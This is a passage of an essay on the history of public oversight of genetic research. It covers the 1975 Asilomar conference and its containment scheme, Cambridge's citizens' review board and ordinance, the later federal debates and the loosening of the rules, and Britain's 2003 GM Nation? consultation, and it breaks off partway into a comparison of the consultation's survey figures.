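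David Baltimore, a virologist and one of the organisers, opened the meeting on Monday. He told the participants to concentrate on which experiments they should do and what precautions these needed, and to expect a draft statement on the last morning. If they couldn't agree, he said, there was nobody else they could turn to. Technical talks took up most of the day. Two British bacteriologists presented evidence that K-12, the strain of *E. coli* that most laboratories used, was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. This evidence bore directly on the main hazard people feared, but according to Fredrickson the debate moved too fast for people to reflect on it, and scientists did not conclude until 1977 that there was no serious risk of K-12 turning into a dangerous germ.

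On Tuesday a working group on plasmids presented a long and cautious scheme for grading experiments. Ephraim Anderson, one of the British bacteriologists, asked its members to raise their hands if they had experience of handling organisms that cause epidemics. They sheepishly admitted that they had too little. The people drafting the rules knew much more about DNA than about how disease spreads. Watson called for ending the moratorium without adopting the group's proposed restrictions, and Maxine Singer, a biochemist at NIH, asked him what had changed since he signed the letter.

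That afternoon, Sydney Brenner of Cambridge led a session on the most useful idea of the week, which was to breed bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside a laboratory. The idea wasn't quite new, but it excited people because it offered a way to resume the work. Some stayed up that night designing a safer virus for carrying genes.

The working group on animal viruses had arrived without a draft because it hadn't realised it owed one, and had written two pages on Sunday night. Most of its members thought that existing precautions for moderately risky tumour viruses would be enough for most experiments. Andrew Lewis of NIH, who worked on SV40 hybrids, disagreed and wanted scientists to put off joining DNA from animal viruses until they had safer carriers for it. A day later the group revised its report and endorsed the use of weakened organisms as well as secure laboratories.

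On Wednesday another group reported on DNA from animals and plants. It put "shotgun" experiments, in which researchers insert random pieces from all of an organism's DNA, in its highest hazard class. This dismayed people who would now need one of the few high-security laboratories.

After dinner the lawyers spoke. Daniel Singer, Maxine Singer's husband, reminded the scientists that the public was paying for the research and would have to have a say in it. Alexander Capron told them to expect regulation. Roger Dworkin explained negligence and strict liability, and suggested that the US secretary of labor might end up with final authority over their experiments. In the Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015), one of the non-scientists recalled that the assignment was to make scientists aware how severely society would punish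 them if a dangerous organism got out. The talks frightened the audience and made the scientists more determined to finish writing the rules themselves. The organisers stayed up that night writing the statement.

Berg had until noon on Thursday to get the draft statement approved. He preferred to reach consensus informally, but Brenner asked for a show of hands on whether work should go on with safeguards, and a great many went up. Agreeing on the details was harder. One man shouted that the organisers had "prostituted" his working group's text. When the lunch bell rang, Berg asked who supported the draft as a provisional statement. Cohen protested that he couldn't support something without seeing the wording. Observers counted four or five hands against. The five known opponents were Cohen, Watson, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, Waclaw Szybalski and Philippe Kourilsky.

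The scientists may have agreed less than the vote indicated. Cohen and Boyer later criticised the process, and based on their claims, the author Henry Bourne suggested that some scientists had been too intimidated to vote as they believed. Grace also notes that the organisers had meant to avoid a vote and issue the report as their own, and that they edited the text afterwards. Some participants disliked the changes.

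The new NIH advisory committee held its first meeting the next day, 28 February, and adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. Ten of its 12 members had been at Asilomar, including Szybalski, who had just voted against the statement.

### How the rules worked

The final text, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), is based on the principle that the greater an experiment's estimated risk, the stronger the containment it needs. The scientists set four levels of containment. Physical containment uses equipment and procedures to keep organisms in. Biological containment uses bacteria that can't survive in nature, so any that escape should die, and carriers, such as plasmids, that can't move into other hosts.

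| Level | Experiments | The laboratory | The organisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazard is measurable and very small, as with bacteria that already swap DNA in nature | Lab coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | Ordinary strains |
| Low | New combinations that seem unlikely to cause disease or spread differently | Also: no sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that makes a spray | Existing strains, with safer ones as they appear |
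| Moderate | A real chance of an organism that causes disease or ecological disruption | Also: gloves, and lower air pressure inside so that air flows inward | Strains that multiply poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | A possible severe danger to staff or the public | Also: air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of exhaust air and waste | Weakened strains that have passed rigorous tests |

Some experiments were to be postponed no matter what precautions scientists took. These experiments included copying DNA from highly dangerous germs, copying toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that could make a harmful product.

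The "Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules" described its risk estimates as "difficult and intuitive" and subject to revision. It also acknowledged that almost nobody knew how long laboratory bacteria survived outside the lab, and that molecular biologists didn't usually do the research needed to find out. The scheme was therefore partly a way of acting before the facts were known, with precautions that scientists could relax later.

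The NIH committee spent the rest of 1975 turning the statement into detailed guidelines. Most of the letters it received about its first full draft called the rules too lax. The members rewrote them, and in December voted on three versions line by line. After considering public comments, Fredrickson issued the guidelines on 23 June 1976. They had four levels of physical containment, from P1, an ordinary laboratory, to P4, a sealed one with air locks and showers. Separately, they had three levels of biological containment for work in *E. coli*:

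- EK1 was the standard K-12 strain with ordinary carriers.
- EK2 was a strain so weakened that, in laboratory tests, no more than one cell in 100 million could keep the inserted DNA going under conditions like those outside.
- EK3 was an EK2 system that had also passed tests in animals, including humans or other primates.

Monkey DNA ranked among the riskier sources of DNA because it could contain hidden viruses able to infect people. Under the Asilomar statement, a researcher who wanted to insert random pieces of it into *E. coli* needed a moderate-risk laboratory and a weakened strain of the bacterium. The 1976 guidelines required either a P3 laboratory with EK3 bacteria or a P4 laboratory, one step more secure, with EK2 bacteria, one step less safe. NIH's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research* confirms that the Asilomar recommendations would have allowed research under less strict conditions.

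From the day it released the guidelines, NIH applied them to its own laboratories and made compliance a condition of funding for others (NIH 1976). According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), the guidelines initially bound nobody else, but other federal agencies later agreed to require the researchers they funded to follow them.

The rules changed how people worked in the lab. Before them, biochemists new to the field handled viruses on open tables and pipetted cultures by mouth, with only a cotton plug to stop the liquid. Grace reports that Berg counts better laboratory safety among Asilomar's most important results. That improvement would have been worth having even if recombinant DNA was harmless.

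### What the organisers kept off the agenda

The organisers excluded the genetic engineering of human beings and the use of the technique in weapons from the conference. One working group still warned about weapons in its report and recommended a ban by treaty. The conference also set no rules for deliberately releasing altered organisms into the environment, as farmers would later do with GM crops. In 1976, NIH told researchers not to attempt such releases for the time being.

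Berg and Baltimore have both said that the conference succeeded because it stuck to scientific questions. They have a point, since the participants had only three and a half days and barely agreed on the laboratory hazards, which were the most immediate ones. If they had also debated the ethics of altering human embryos, they would probably have left with no rules at all. But the need for a short agenda at one meeting doesn't explain why nobody planned another, with other people, to discuss the questions left out.

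On Wednesday morning, participants at Asilomar received an open letter from Science for the People, a left-wing organisation of scientists. Its writers knew the field well, and one of them, Jonathan Beckwith, had led the first team to isolate a gene. In *Open Letter to the Asilomar Conference on Hazards of Recombinant DNA*, Ausubel, Beckwith and colleagues wrote that decisions about recombinant DNA research "must not be made without public participation" and that molecular biologists couldn't regulate the work wisely on their own. They wanted the moratorium to continue until several proposals for widening public input had taken effect.

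The conference never formally discussed the letter, and scientific talks filled the rest of the morning. Science for the People later gave a fuller reason for its demand in *Dealing With Experts*, which points out that scientists whose careers depend on exploiting a discovery quickly may have different interests from most working people. That is a reason for someone else to check their judgment of the risks, though it doesn't show that they got the risks wrong. Kourilsky complained that ecologists with a global view were also absent, but the remedy for that was to invite more kinds of scientist rather than the public.

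### Whether Asilomar worked

Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* reports that the historian Luis Campos described three competing memories of the conference at an anniversary meeting in 2025. Some people remember it as a model of responsible self-government, others as a needless scare that disrupted science, and others as an elitist gathering that shut people out.

Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that the Asilomar conference had let geneticists "push research to its limits without endangering public health". Benjamin Hurlbut, Krishanu Saha and Sheila Jasanoff, who study the relation of science to society, objected in *CRISPR Democracy* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2015) that this sentence gives geneticists a right to push research to its limits and treats technical dangers as the only good reason to stop them. In their view, the scientists at Asilomar narrowed the discussion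 to the risks they understood best, so that everyone else had to defer to them. The public then reopened the excluded questions during the long fight over GM crops.

They are right that the conference had no answer on release. They also write that the difference between laboratory and industrial scale never entered the discussion, but the 1975 statement warned of serious problems if industry, medicine and agriculture used the methods on a large scale. It asked researchers to defer some large cultures for that reason. It's also hard to blame one conference for the fight over crops, because governments had about 20 years between Asilomar and the first large plantings to ask the public about release.

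Hurlbut made a broader charge in a January 2025 *Science* article, excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society. He argued that the conference's real legacy is a habit of scientific self-regulation, which may win public acquiescence for a while but eventually breeds distrust. Berg believes instead that scientists earned trust by exposing the dangers of their own work and letting reporters watch. Events in the few years after the conference weighed against Berg's claim. A panel of residents in Cambridge, Massachusetts, was soon reviewing the research, and Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists had made public policy in private. Fredrickson counts half a decade of recriminations. But we can't tell from these events whether distrust would have been greater if the scientists had kept quiet.

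Fredrickson would bar anyone judging Asilomar from citing either the absence of the feared hazards or the later benefits of recombinant DNA, since the participants knew of neither. The complaint that the conference was a needless scare usually fails this standard, because it relies on the research having turned out to be fairly safe. The standard is a good one, because a precaution against a small chance of disaster can be sensible even if the disaster was never going to happen. It also weakens Berg's praise, because if there was no danger, the safety of the following decades is no evidence that the rules worked.

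Grace tried to work out whether the precautions would have worked against a real danger, but couldn't reach a firm answer. The weakened bacteria turned out to be hardier than their makers believed. She also gives an example in which organisms escape about once a month and the precautions halve the chance of an outbreak. If the organisms cause a brief stomach ache, the precautions halve the harm. If a single outbreak would destroy civilisation, they delay it by only about a month. The scientists showed that they could pause certain experiments, but nobody knows whether they would have shut down most of their field on a strong suspicion without proof. Many of them wanted to get back to work and keep legislators away, and some thought that nobody should ever restrict science.

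Scientists did restrict their own research, though, which few people do when their careers are at stake. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) compares the 1975 statement to a promise, specific enough for NIH to turn into rules. The essay also objects that the public was mainly an audience.

Berg and Baltimore both told Grace that the Asilomar format suits scientific questions but would not suit an issue such as stem-cell research, where people disagree about morals. Recombinant DNA raised both kinds of question. Bacteriologists were the right people to judge whether K-12 could spread a tumour gene, and Asilomar would have handled that question better with more of them in the room. The moral question was how many deaths among strangers cancer research could justify, and the people who might have died had no say in it.

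## How a city, Congress and the public entered the recombinant DNA debate, 1976–1982

On 23 June 1976, the day NIH issued its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, opened a public hearing on the safety of recombinant DNA research in the city. Nobody at Asilomar had represented the people who lived near laboratories. At the hearing, residents could hear the scientists questioned, and their council had the legal power to stop the work.

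### Harvard's laboratory and the two hearings

Harvard University wanted to turn part of its Biological Laboratories into a P3 laboratory, the second most secure of NIH's four levels. In February it advertised a public meeting in the classified section of a local newspaper. The notice mentioned tumours, viruses and plasmids but not recombinant DNA, and few people came, according to *Asilomar Goes Underground*, Scheffler's (2025) history of the local rules.

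The first objections came from Harvard's own biologists. Ruth Hubbard asked whether visitors to the building might become infected, and Carroll Williams said he would move his offices if the university went ahead. Some of the worried scientists invited city councillor Barbara Ackermann to watch an internal review. Then, on 8 June, the *Boston Phoenix* ran a cover story called "Biohazards at Harvard", and one of the mayor's secretaries noticed it.

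The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, had been picking fights with Harvard for years and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard to solve the city's parking problem. But he also had a serious interest in the subject. He suspected that his father had died of a disease caught at work in Cambridge, and his voters lived in the industrial east of the city, where residents had long complained that nobody considered their health when deciding where to put worksites.

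The first hearing filled City Hall. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* describes schoolchildren singing "This Land is Your Land" and, as one professor remembered it, an official dressed as the American flag. A transcript in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976) records Mayor Vellucci telling the Harvard delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet", meaning abbreviations, because most people in the room were lay people. He asked whether the experiments would be safer in a P4 laboratory in an unpopulated area than in a P3 laboratory in one of the nation's most crowded cities. That was a good question, because the NIH rules graded the inside of a laboratory and did not mention its surroundings. When he asked the dean of Harvard's School of Public Health how he would feel if the laboratory were in his own town, the dean admitted that he would sympathise with the mayor.

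The hearings were less open than they looked. In Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976), the group's Boston chapter complained that Harvard's representatives had arranged the list of speakers, on both sides, for both evenings. At the second hearing, on 7 July, the council voted 5–4 for a moratorium and agreed to set up a citizens' board to study the hazards.

Accounts of the moratorium differ, mostly because some don't count its extensions. The council first voted for three months, then added another three, to early January 1977. Dalton reports in *DNA, Eventually* that Vellucci asked for 90 more days on 5 January and got 30. Those ran out at about the time the council passed its ordinance, on 7 February, for a total of seven months, the figure in The Economist's *One city’s concern*. Scheffler writes that the moratorium covered all recombinant DNA work, but Science for the People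 complained at the time that it covered only experiments that needed P3 or P4 laboratories. The latter is more likely to be right, since the city then asked its board specifically about P3 research.

### The Cambridge Experimentation Review Board

In a letter of 6 August (City of Cambridge, 1976), the city manager, James Sullivan, explained to the council how he had chosen the board. Some people had urged him to seat supporters and opponents of the research along with a few neutral citizens. He refused because he expected the two sides to spend their time trying to sway the neutral members. Others wanted a panel of biologists and geneticists. He rejected that too, reasoning that the city had the problem only because scientists disagreed about the hazards. He also thought it would be extremely difficult to find knowledgeable scientists without preconceived views.

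Sullivan approached residents "from different walks of life" and different parts of the city. The nine members included a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board, a public health nurse, a structural engineer, a businessman who had been mayor, a former city councillor and a member of a neighbourhood committee. Two were doctors, one of them a specialist in infectious disease. None of the nine did laboratory research. Sullivan did not draw lots, and nearly half the members had worked in health care, so the group was hardly a cross-section of Cambridge. He also did not exclude everyone with a leaning. Sheldon Krimsky of Tufts University, who later wrote a history of the controversy, was close to Science for the People.

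The board could hire consultants with Sullivan's approval, request reports from the biohazard committees at Harvard and MIT, and inspect laboratory designs. Like a court, it wanted proof "beyond all reasonable doubt" that the research was safe for the city, and on 23 November it held a debate between supporters and opponents, with its members as the jury. By January it had heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours, whereas the whole Asilomar conference had lasted three and a half days.

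Meanwhile, scientists argued their case to the public. They debated on the radio and in a church, and set up stalls in the street. They also brought councillors' representatives to the laboratories. The Harvard Crimson reported booths for and against the research at a market in Kendall Square.

The board reported on 5 January 1977. It found unanimously that P3 research could go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with some additions:

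- All P3 experiments had to use bacteria of at least the EK2 grade, the strains weakened so that they would rarely survive outside a laboratory. NIH allowed ordinary K-12 for some of this work.
- Nobody could do P4 research in the city.
- The universities' biohazard committees had to include laboratory technicians, and workers had to have safety training, as the National Library of Medicine notes.
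- Institutions had to monitor the health of their researchers.
- A new five-member Cambridge Biohazards Committee would oversee all recombinant DNA work in the city.

Daniel Hayes, the former mayor who by then chaired the board, said the board had taken its additions from other groups' reports. The EK2 rule came from a University of Michigan study. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist who supported the research, thought this rule was stricter than necessary, because with it the guidelines would be safe even for P4 experiments. But the board impressed both him and George Wald, a Nobel laureate who opposed the research. Wald praised its "sober judgement" even though it had just decided against him.

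The council adopted the recommendations on 7 February. Dalton reports in *City Council Approves DNA Research* that Vellucci proposed a complete ban, lost, and then joined the other eight councillors to make the vote unanimous. Vellucci filed an affidavit to record that he was still opposed. Ackermann, who had steered the ordinance through, said the city couldn't stop the research because scientists would do it in their basements in the next town.

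The rules hindered researchers. David Baltimore, by then a Nobel laureate at MIT, complained to the provost that he wanted to do experiments that NIH permitted and Cambridge forbade. Walter Gilbert of Harvard, fearing delay, took important gene-cloning experiments to Porton Down, the British biological warfare laboratory. The moratorium affected Harvard less than the headlines implied, because its P3 laboratory, unlike MIT's, wasn't due to be ready until May or June 1977.

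### Nearly the same answer as Asilomar

The scientists at Asilomar and the citizens' board in Cambridge considered much the same safety question. Both concluded that the work should continue, with containment matched to the risk and a ban on the most dangerous experiments. The lay people on the board were able to follow the dispute and did not react with panic.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because the two groups did not work independently. Sullivan instructed the board to review the NIH guidelines, and the members received copies before they first met. People given a few months to improve a detailed set of rules will probably end up with something similar. Much of the testimony also came from scientists who had already spent years on the subject. Even so, the mayor wanted the board to recommend against P3 research, and it was free to do so.

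Some of what the Cambridge ordinance added reflected the concerns of people whom Asilomar had left out. In the spring of 1976, Science for the People had surveyed 150 technicians, graduate students and others at MIT and drawn attention to poor training and a lack of clean places to eat. Asilomar's rules covered how technicians should work safely, while the Cambridge rules gave them a place on the committees that supervised the work. The ordinance also legally bound everyone in the city, whereas the NIH guidelines were a condition of federal funding.

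The board did not widen the debate much beyond safety. Its report correctly put the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering outside its charge, because Sullivan had asked only about public health. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who worked in Gilbert's laboratory, later complained that the Cambridge debate had been almost all about accidental release and had ignored deliberate misuse. The organisers of Asilomar had also left weapons and human genetic engineering off their agenda. The lay people on the Cambridge panel were answering a question that an official had written, so we can't know from this case what the city's residents would have said about altering human beings, or whether they would have thought the benefits of the research worth any risk to them.

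### Kennedy's charge and the failed bills

Senator Edward Kennedy held his first hearings on recombinant DNA two months after the Asilomar conference. He complained that scientists had made public policy in private, which was largely fair, since the organisers of the conference had chosen the guests and written the statement that NIH then adopted. By July 1976 he was friendlier, and congratulated Fredrickson, the NIH director, for involving people from outside research in the guidelines. The same day, he and Senator Jacob Javits wrote to President Ford about applying those guidelines to other federal agencies and to private companies, which NIH could not compel to follow them.

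A committee of federal agencies recommended legislation in March 1977, and members of both houses proposed bills that year. Kennedy's bill would have created a federal commission to license and inspect laboratories. The commission could have revoked licences and fined scientists up to $10,000 a day, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*. The bill let cities set stricter rules, but many scientists wanted a single federal standard that would override local rules in places like Cambridge.

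Biologists who had started the public discussion were now lobbying to contain it. Berg wrote to a senator in 1977 that the experience had become "nightmarish and disastrous", according to the science-history magazine Distillations. New York's legislature passed a restrictive bill, but the governor vetoed it that summer after intense lobbying by Norton Zinder and others. Zinder had signed the 1974 letter calling for a moratorium.

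Kennedy put off action on his bill in September 1977, as scientists presented new evidence that the hazards were smaller than they had feared. The legislation died in a House committee, partly because its chairman and the chairman of the subcommittee drafting the bill disliked each other, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015). Congress examined the scientists' rules at length but never passed a law on recombinant DNA research. NIH remained responsible for the rules, and companies remained free to ignore them except in places with a law like Cambridge's.

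### Falmouth and the looser rules

The new evidence came largely from people who studied infection. In June 1977 about 50 scientists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to assess the risk of experiments with *E. coli* K-12. Unlike Asilomar, the meeting drew heavily on specialists in gut bacteria and epidemics. They reviewed several kinds of evidence:

- When volunteers swallowed K-12, the bacteria disappeared from their bodies within days.
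- Researchers had deliberately given K-12 genes that help other strains of *E. coli* to cause disease, and it still didn't become a dangerous germ.
- Laboratories had used the strain for decades without any known outbreak among the people who handled it.

Sherwood Gorbach, who chaired the meeting, wrote to Fredrickson that the participants unanimously agreed that inserting foreign DNA could not turn K-12 into a germ capable of causing an epidemic. This did not establish that recombinant DNA was safe, because an organism can harm the person who swallows it without starting an epidemic. Some participants also pointed out that they had not settled whether K-12 might pass foreign genes to hardier bacteria in the gut.

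A meeting at Ascot, England, in January 1978 concluded that an animal virus's DNA was generally less hazardous inside E. coli K-12 than the virus itself. Mertz and Pollack had raised a similar question in 1971, which led Berg to stop his experiment.

After a public hearing in September, the government issued much looser rules in December 1978, which exempted about a third of experiments and lowered the containment for many others. The most direct test of the original fear was not published until March 1979. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of NIH had led a project to put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that infects mice, into K-12. Mice that were fed or injected with the live bacteria did not become infected with polyoma. When the researchers used a bacterial virus as the carrier and injected DNA with two joined copies of polyoma's genes, they got some infections, though far less easily than with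 polyoma itself. NIH took the results as reassuring and relaxed the rules for most K-12 work again in January 1980. Critics replied that the experiment had also found a new route of infection.

The same revision brought more outsiders into the process. The NIH advisory committee had started as a group of scientists and added a political scientist and an ethicist in 1976. In December 1978 Joseph Califano, the cabinet secretary responsible for NIH, enlarged it to 25 members and reserved about a third of the places for people with backgrounds in law, ethics, public health and similar fields. Krimsky was one of the appointees. Each institution also had to appoint at least two outsiders to its biosafety committee, a requirement similar in spirit to the Cambridge rules.

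These members did not stop the rules from loosening further, and it's hard to know why. They may have found the evidence convincing, as the Cambridge board had found the earlier case for containment, but they were also outnumbered two to one. The committee as a whole gave its clearest sign of independence in 1982, when it considered a proposal by Baltimore and another biologist to make the guidelines voluntary. It lowered the requirements again but kept them compulsory for institutions with NIH money.

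Both the strict and the loose rules depended on information that scientists produced. People at the public hearings in Cambridge could ask what would happen if bacteria got into a sewer, but only bacteriologists could find out how long the bacteria would live there.

### Whether the ordinance helped to build an industry

Many researchers expected the ordinance to drive science out of Cambridge. The city now has the densest cluster of biotechnology companies in the world. Maryann Feldman and Nichola Lowe, who study regional economies, have argued that the ordinance helped anchor the industry there, because an open process had informed residents and given companies settled rules. They drew on MIT's oral histories and on interviews with entrepreneurs and activists.

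The most useful evidence on consultation in *Constructing entrepreneurial advantage* (Lowe and Feldman, 2008) is its comparison of Cambridge with Berkeley, California. Berkeley adopted an identical ordinance, but scientists and entrepreneurs there came to see it in the opposite way from those in Cambridge. Since the rules were the same, Lowe and Feldman attribute the difference to how the two cities had adopted them, especially how much citizens took part and learned about the technology. If they are right, the hearings had an effect that good rules alone would not have had.

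But two cities make a small sample, and they differed in other ways. Cetus, a Berkeley company, put its recombinant DNA laboratories in neighbouring Emeryville, while companies near Cambridge had fewer welcoming towns nearby. Interviews are also imperfect evidence here, because people explaining a decision years later already know that the industry succeeded.

Scheffler found company documents from the time that support part of the argument. Biogen, a company founded in Geneva by a group that included Gilbert, looked for an American site in 1980. An investor warned against Cambridge because of its biohazard committee. Biogen's scientific advisers wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, which in practice meant Cambridge, and an executive wrote that "the battle" had already been fought there while surrounding towns remained uncertain. In The Harvard Crimson's *The Gene Splicers Return* (1980), the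 company's lawyer publicly gave much the same reason, saying there was "a degree of predictability in dealing with Cambridge". The internal documents are stronger evidence than his statement, because Biogen was asking the city for permission when he made it.

Biogen even helped to bring the rules back. A 1978 city ordinance had repealed them by mistake, and nobody seems to have noticed until the company's letter of inquiry revealed it. The council passed a new version in April 1981 by eight votes to one, with Vellucci against. The new version added a separate process for growing bacteria in large volumes and made companies share the cost of enforcement. Biogen accepted inspections and fees but resisted an annual permit review, because spending millions on a building would be risky if the city could withdraw permission every year.

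The Genetics Institute, a company founded by the Harvard biochemist Mark Ptashne, chose a building in Somerville, which bordered Cambridge but had no ordinance on recombinant DNA. Ptashne said he would willingly swallow anything his laboratory made. About 200 residents came to a meeting in early 1981, where an alderman asked how they were supposed to feel about something that had frightened scientists five years before. The company gave up on the site, opened in Boston after another dispute with neighbours, and settled in Cambridge in 1982.

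These documents show companies choosing between Cambridge and nearby towns, all within reach of the same universities. They don't show that the ordinance brought the industry to the region. MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom* (2025), a news article about Scheffler's research, gives the universities' supply of talent as another reason companies settled there. California's industry also grew quickly, and companies there sought out lenient towns. At most, the evidence supports the conclusion that settled rules made Cambridge more attractive than places where the debate had not yet started. A strict rule imposed without hearings might in theory have given companies the same predictability, but Somerville's experience suggests that residents would have demanded a say when the first company arrived.

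Money also helped change minds in Cambridge. In 1980 a former member of the citizens' board told a hearing that she and her neighbours near Biogen's site were "very, very frightened". But when Biogen applied to build a pilot factory in May 1982, nobody turned up to object. The company had promised jobs, and a recent state limit on property taxes had left the city needing revenue. That year Vellucci told the head of the Genetics Institute privately that he would "roast" him at the public hearing but wanted the company in Cambridge.

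## Britain's public debate on genetically modified crops, 1996–2004

Asilomar had set no rules for releasing altered organisms, and when companies began to sell genetically modified (GM) crops, governments had to decide whether farmers could plant them. In the European Union, member states decided together on each crop, relying on specialist committees to assess the company's evidence about risks to health and the environment. In 2003, seven years after GM food first reached British shops, the British government asked the public what they thought in a national debate called GM Nation?

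### Tomato paste, soya and mad cow disease

GM tomato paste, one of the first GM products, went on sale in 1996, labelled as GM. The Open University's *Achieving public dialogue*, a course on science and the public, describes its arrival as relatively uncontroversial. Soya shipments from the United States and Canada, however, mixed GM beans with conventional ones, so shoppers couldn't tell which foods contained them. People began to worry about labelling, health and the environment, and commercial planting stayed on hold for years. In the polls that Ipsos' *GM Food* compares, support for GM food fell from 31 per cent in December 1996 to 22 per cent in June 1998 and 14 per cent in February 2003, though the pollsters changed the wording slightly after 1998.

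The timing was also bad. For years, British ministers had assured the public that beef was safe despite bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or mad cow disease), a fatal brain disease of cattle. In 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras. In March 1996 the government admitted that BSE had probably caused a new and fatal brain disease in people. The first GM soya arrived later that year.

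People still brought up BSE when the government asked them about GM crops in 2003. *UK public strongly rejects GM foods*, published by the campaign site GMWatch, reproduces part of the official report, in which the debate's steering board describes a "double lesson" that people took from such disasters: officials might not know enough to make the right decision, and they might be too close to the producers. Both concerns are about officials, so explaining how crops are genetically modified would not have answered them.

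### The deficit model

The deficit model holds that people oppose a technology because they lack scientific knowledge, so teaching them the facts should win them over. Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues, the debate's official but independent evaluators, write in *The origins of the debate* that British policy had moved decisively away from this view. It survived in Parliament, though. In July 2002 Eric Joyce, a Labour MP, blamed the pitch of the debate for "a considerable degree of misperception in the public mind" about risks and benefits, according to Hansard (2002), the official record. He added that people weren't wrong to be concerned.

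In *Perceptions and Public Policy*, Pidgeon (2004) reproduces a list by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff that mocked the model's history by setting out what risk communicators had tried since the 1970s. They began by getting the numbers right, then told people the numbers, then explained what they meant, and at the seventh step tried to "make people partners".

Wynne's study of Cumbrian sheep farmers had already given evidence against the deficit model, because the farmers distrusted officials partly for good reasons. But the reactions of a few dozen farmers with expert knowledge of sheep can't show how most people would respond to more information. A better test would let people without strong views learn about a technology, then check whether they became more favourable to it. The organisers of GM Nation? did something close to this.

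### Two reviews, a debate and the field trials

The idea came from the Agriculture and Environment Biotechnology Commission, an advisory body, in a September 2001 report called *Crops on Trial*. Margaret Beckett, the environment secretary, accepted it the next year. She set up three exercises in parallel, and later summarised the results to the House of Commons, as Hansard (2004) records:

- A science review, under the government's chief scientist, found no scientific case for ruling out all GM crops. It reported no verifiable ill effects from seven years of people and animals eating them, but also some gaps in knowledge, and advised judging each crop separately.
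- An economic review by the prime minister's Strategy Unit concluded that the available crops offered British farmers only small benefits, though later ones might offer more.
- An independent steering board, chaired by Professor Malcolm Grant, ran the public debate.

Field trials had begun earlier. In 1998 English Nature, the government's wildlife adviser, was worried about crops engineered to survive a powerful weedkiller, because farmers could spray them and kill every other plant in the field, including the weeds that insects and birds live on. In the farm-scale trials, researchers sowed half of a field with the GM crop and half with a conventional crop. The farmer treated each half with its own weedkillers, and the researchers counted the remaining plants and insects.

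The trials therefore tested how farmers would manage the crops, not whether GM food was safe to eat. The results for three crops came out on 16 October 2003, three months after the public debate closed, so people at the meetings had to argue about the environment without the best evidence. According to the Open University course, separating social questions from scientific and economic ones was especially unhelpful.

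### Six weeks, £500,000 and 36,557 forms

The board had little money. According to a document on GMWatch, the government first budgeted £250,000, while the Netherlands had allocated €4.5 million to its own debate. In *GM*, an Open University transcript of interviews, Grant recalls telling the government it had completely under-costed the work. He got the budget doubled and the timetable extended, but still thought the board "ran the debate on empty".

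Grant's board tried to let the public write its own questions, whereas in Cambridge, Massachusetts, an official had written the question for the citizens' board. Grant's board held workshops, mostly with people who had no involvement in the subject. Participants raised issues such as choice, uncertainty and trust, and the board based its questionnaire on these discussions.

The debate opened in Birmingham on 3 June 2003 with the first of six regional meetings. Participants debated in small groups around tables, but they were not typical of the general public. According to a Consumers' Association observer's notes, posted by GMWatch, about 60 per cent of the Birmingham audience were journalists, scientists, farmers, campaigners, board members, biotechnology company representatives and US embassy officials. Local groups then organised their own meetings, and by 18 July there had been more than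 600.

Anyone could fill in the questionnaire, which had 13 statements to agree or disagree with and two open questions about GM. The board sent out about 70,000 paper copies and put the form online. It received 36,557 replies, about half of them online, according to the extract from its report in GMWatch's *Most Britons 'oppose GM crops'/Read the report* (2003). Of those who replied, 69 per cent said they had not been to a meeting on GM before the debate.

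The board also knew that volunteers might not represent the population. As a check, it recruited 77 people into ten discussion groups, excluding anyone who already knew much about the controversy or was involved in it. It called this the "narrow-but-deep" part of the debate.

### The volunteers and the population

Of the people who returned a form, 54 per cent never wanted to see GM crops in British fields. Another 18 per cent would accept them only if there was no risk of contaminating other crops, and 13 per cent wanted more research first. Only 2 per cent would accept them in any circumstances. A majority opposed GM on every statement except one, about growing non-food crops for medicine, where 23 per cent saw useful benefits, 41 per cent disagreed and 35 per cent were unsure.

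Horlick-Jones's team commissioned its own survey from the polling company MORI, which interviewed 1,363 people at home between 19 July and 12 September 2003. MORI set quotas and weighted the answers to match the British population. In this sample, 36 per cent opposed GM food, 13 per cent supported it and 39 per cent did neither. Most of the rest said they didn't know.

| Subject | People who returned forms | People in the survey |
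|---|---|---|
| Overall view | 54% never want GM crops grown in the UK | 36% oppose GM food |
| Too little is known about long-term effects on health | 93% agree | 85% agree |
| Confident that regulation is adequate | 7% | 19% |
| Could benefit consumers (on the forms: cheaper food) | 14% agree | 45% agree |
| Could benefit developing countries | 13% agree | 56% agree |

The two groups weren't asked identical questions, so small differences in their answers mean little. Both were worried about health, and few people in either trusted the regulators. They differed most over benefits, with most of the volunteers rejecting the case for GM crops altogether, while the wider public thought the crops might do some good but didn't trust the people in charge of them. In the survey, 56 per cent said they had mixed feelings.

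The survey has limits too. It recorded first reactions, and 60 per cent of respondents said they weren't well informed. MORI had asked the same question about GM food in June and found 46 per cent opposed, so the 36 per cent figure shouldn't carry too much weight by itself.

### How 36 per cent can become 85 per cent

The gap between the forms and the survey is mostly what one would expect when anyone who wants to can take part, because people with strong views are more likely to do so.

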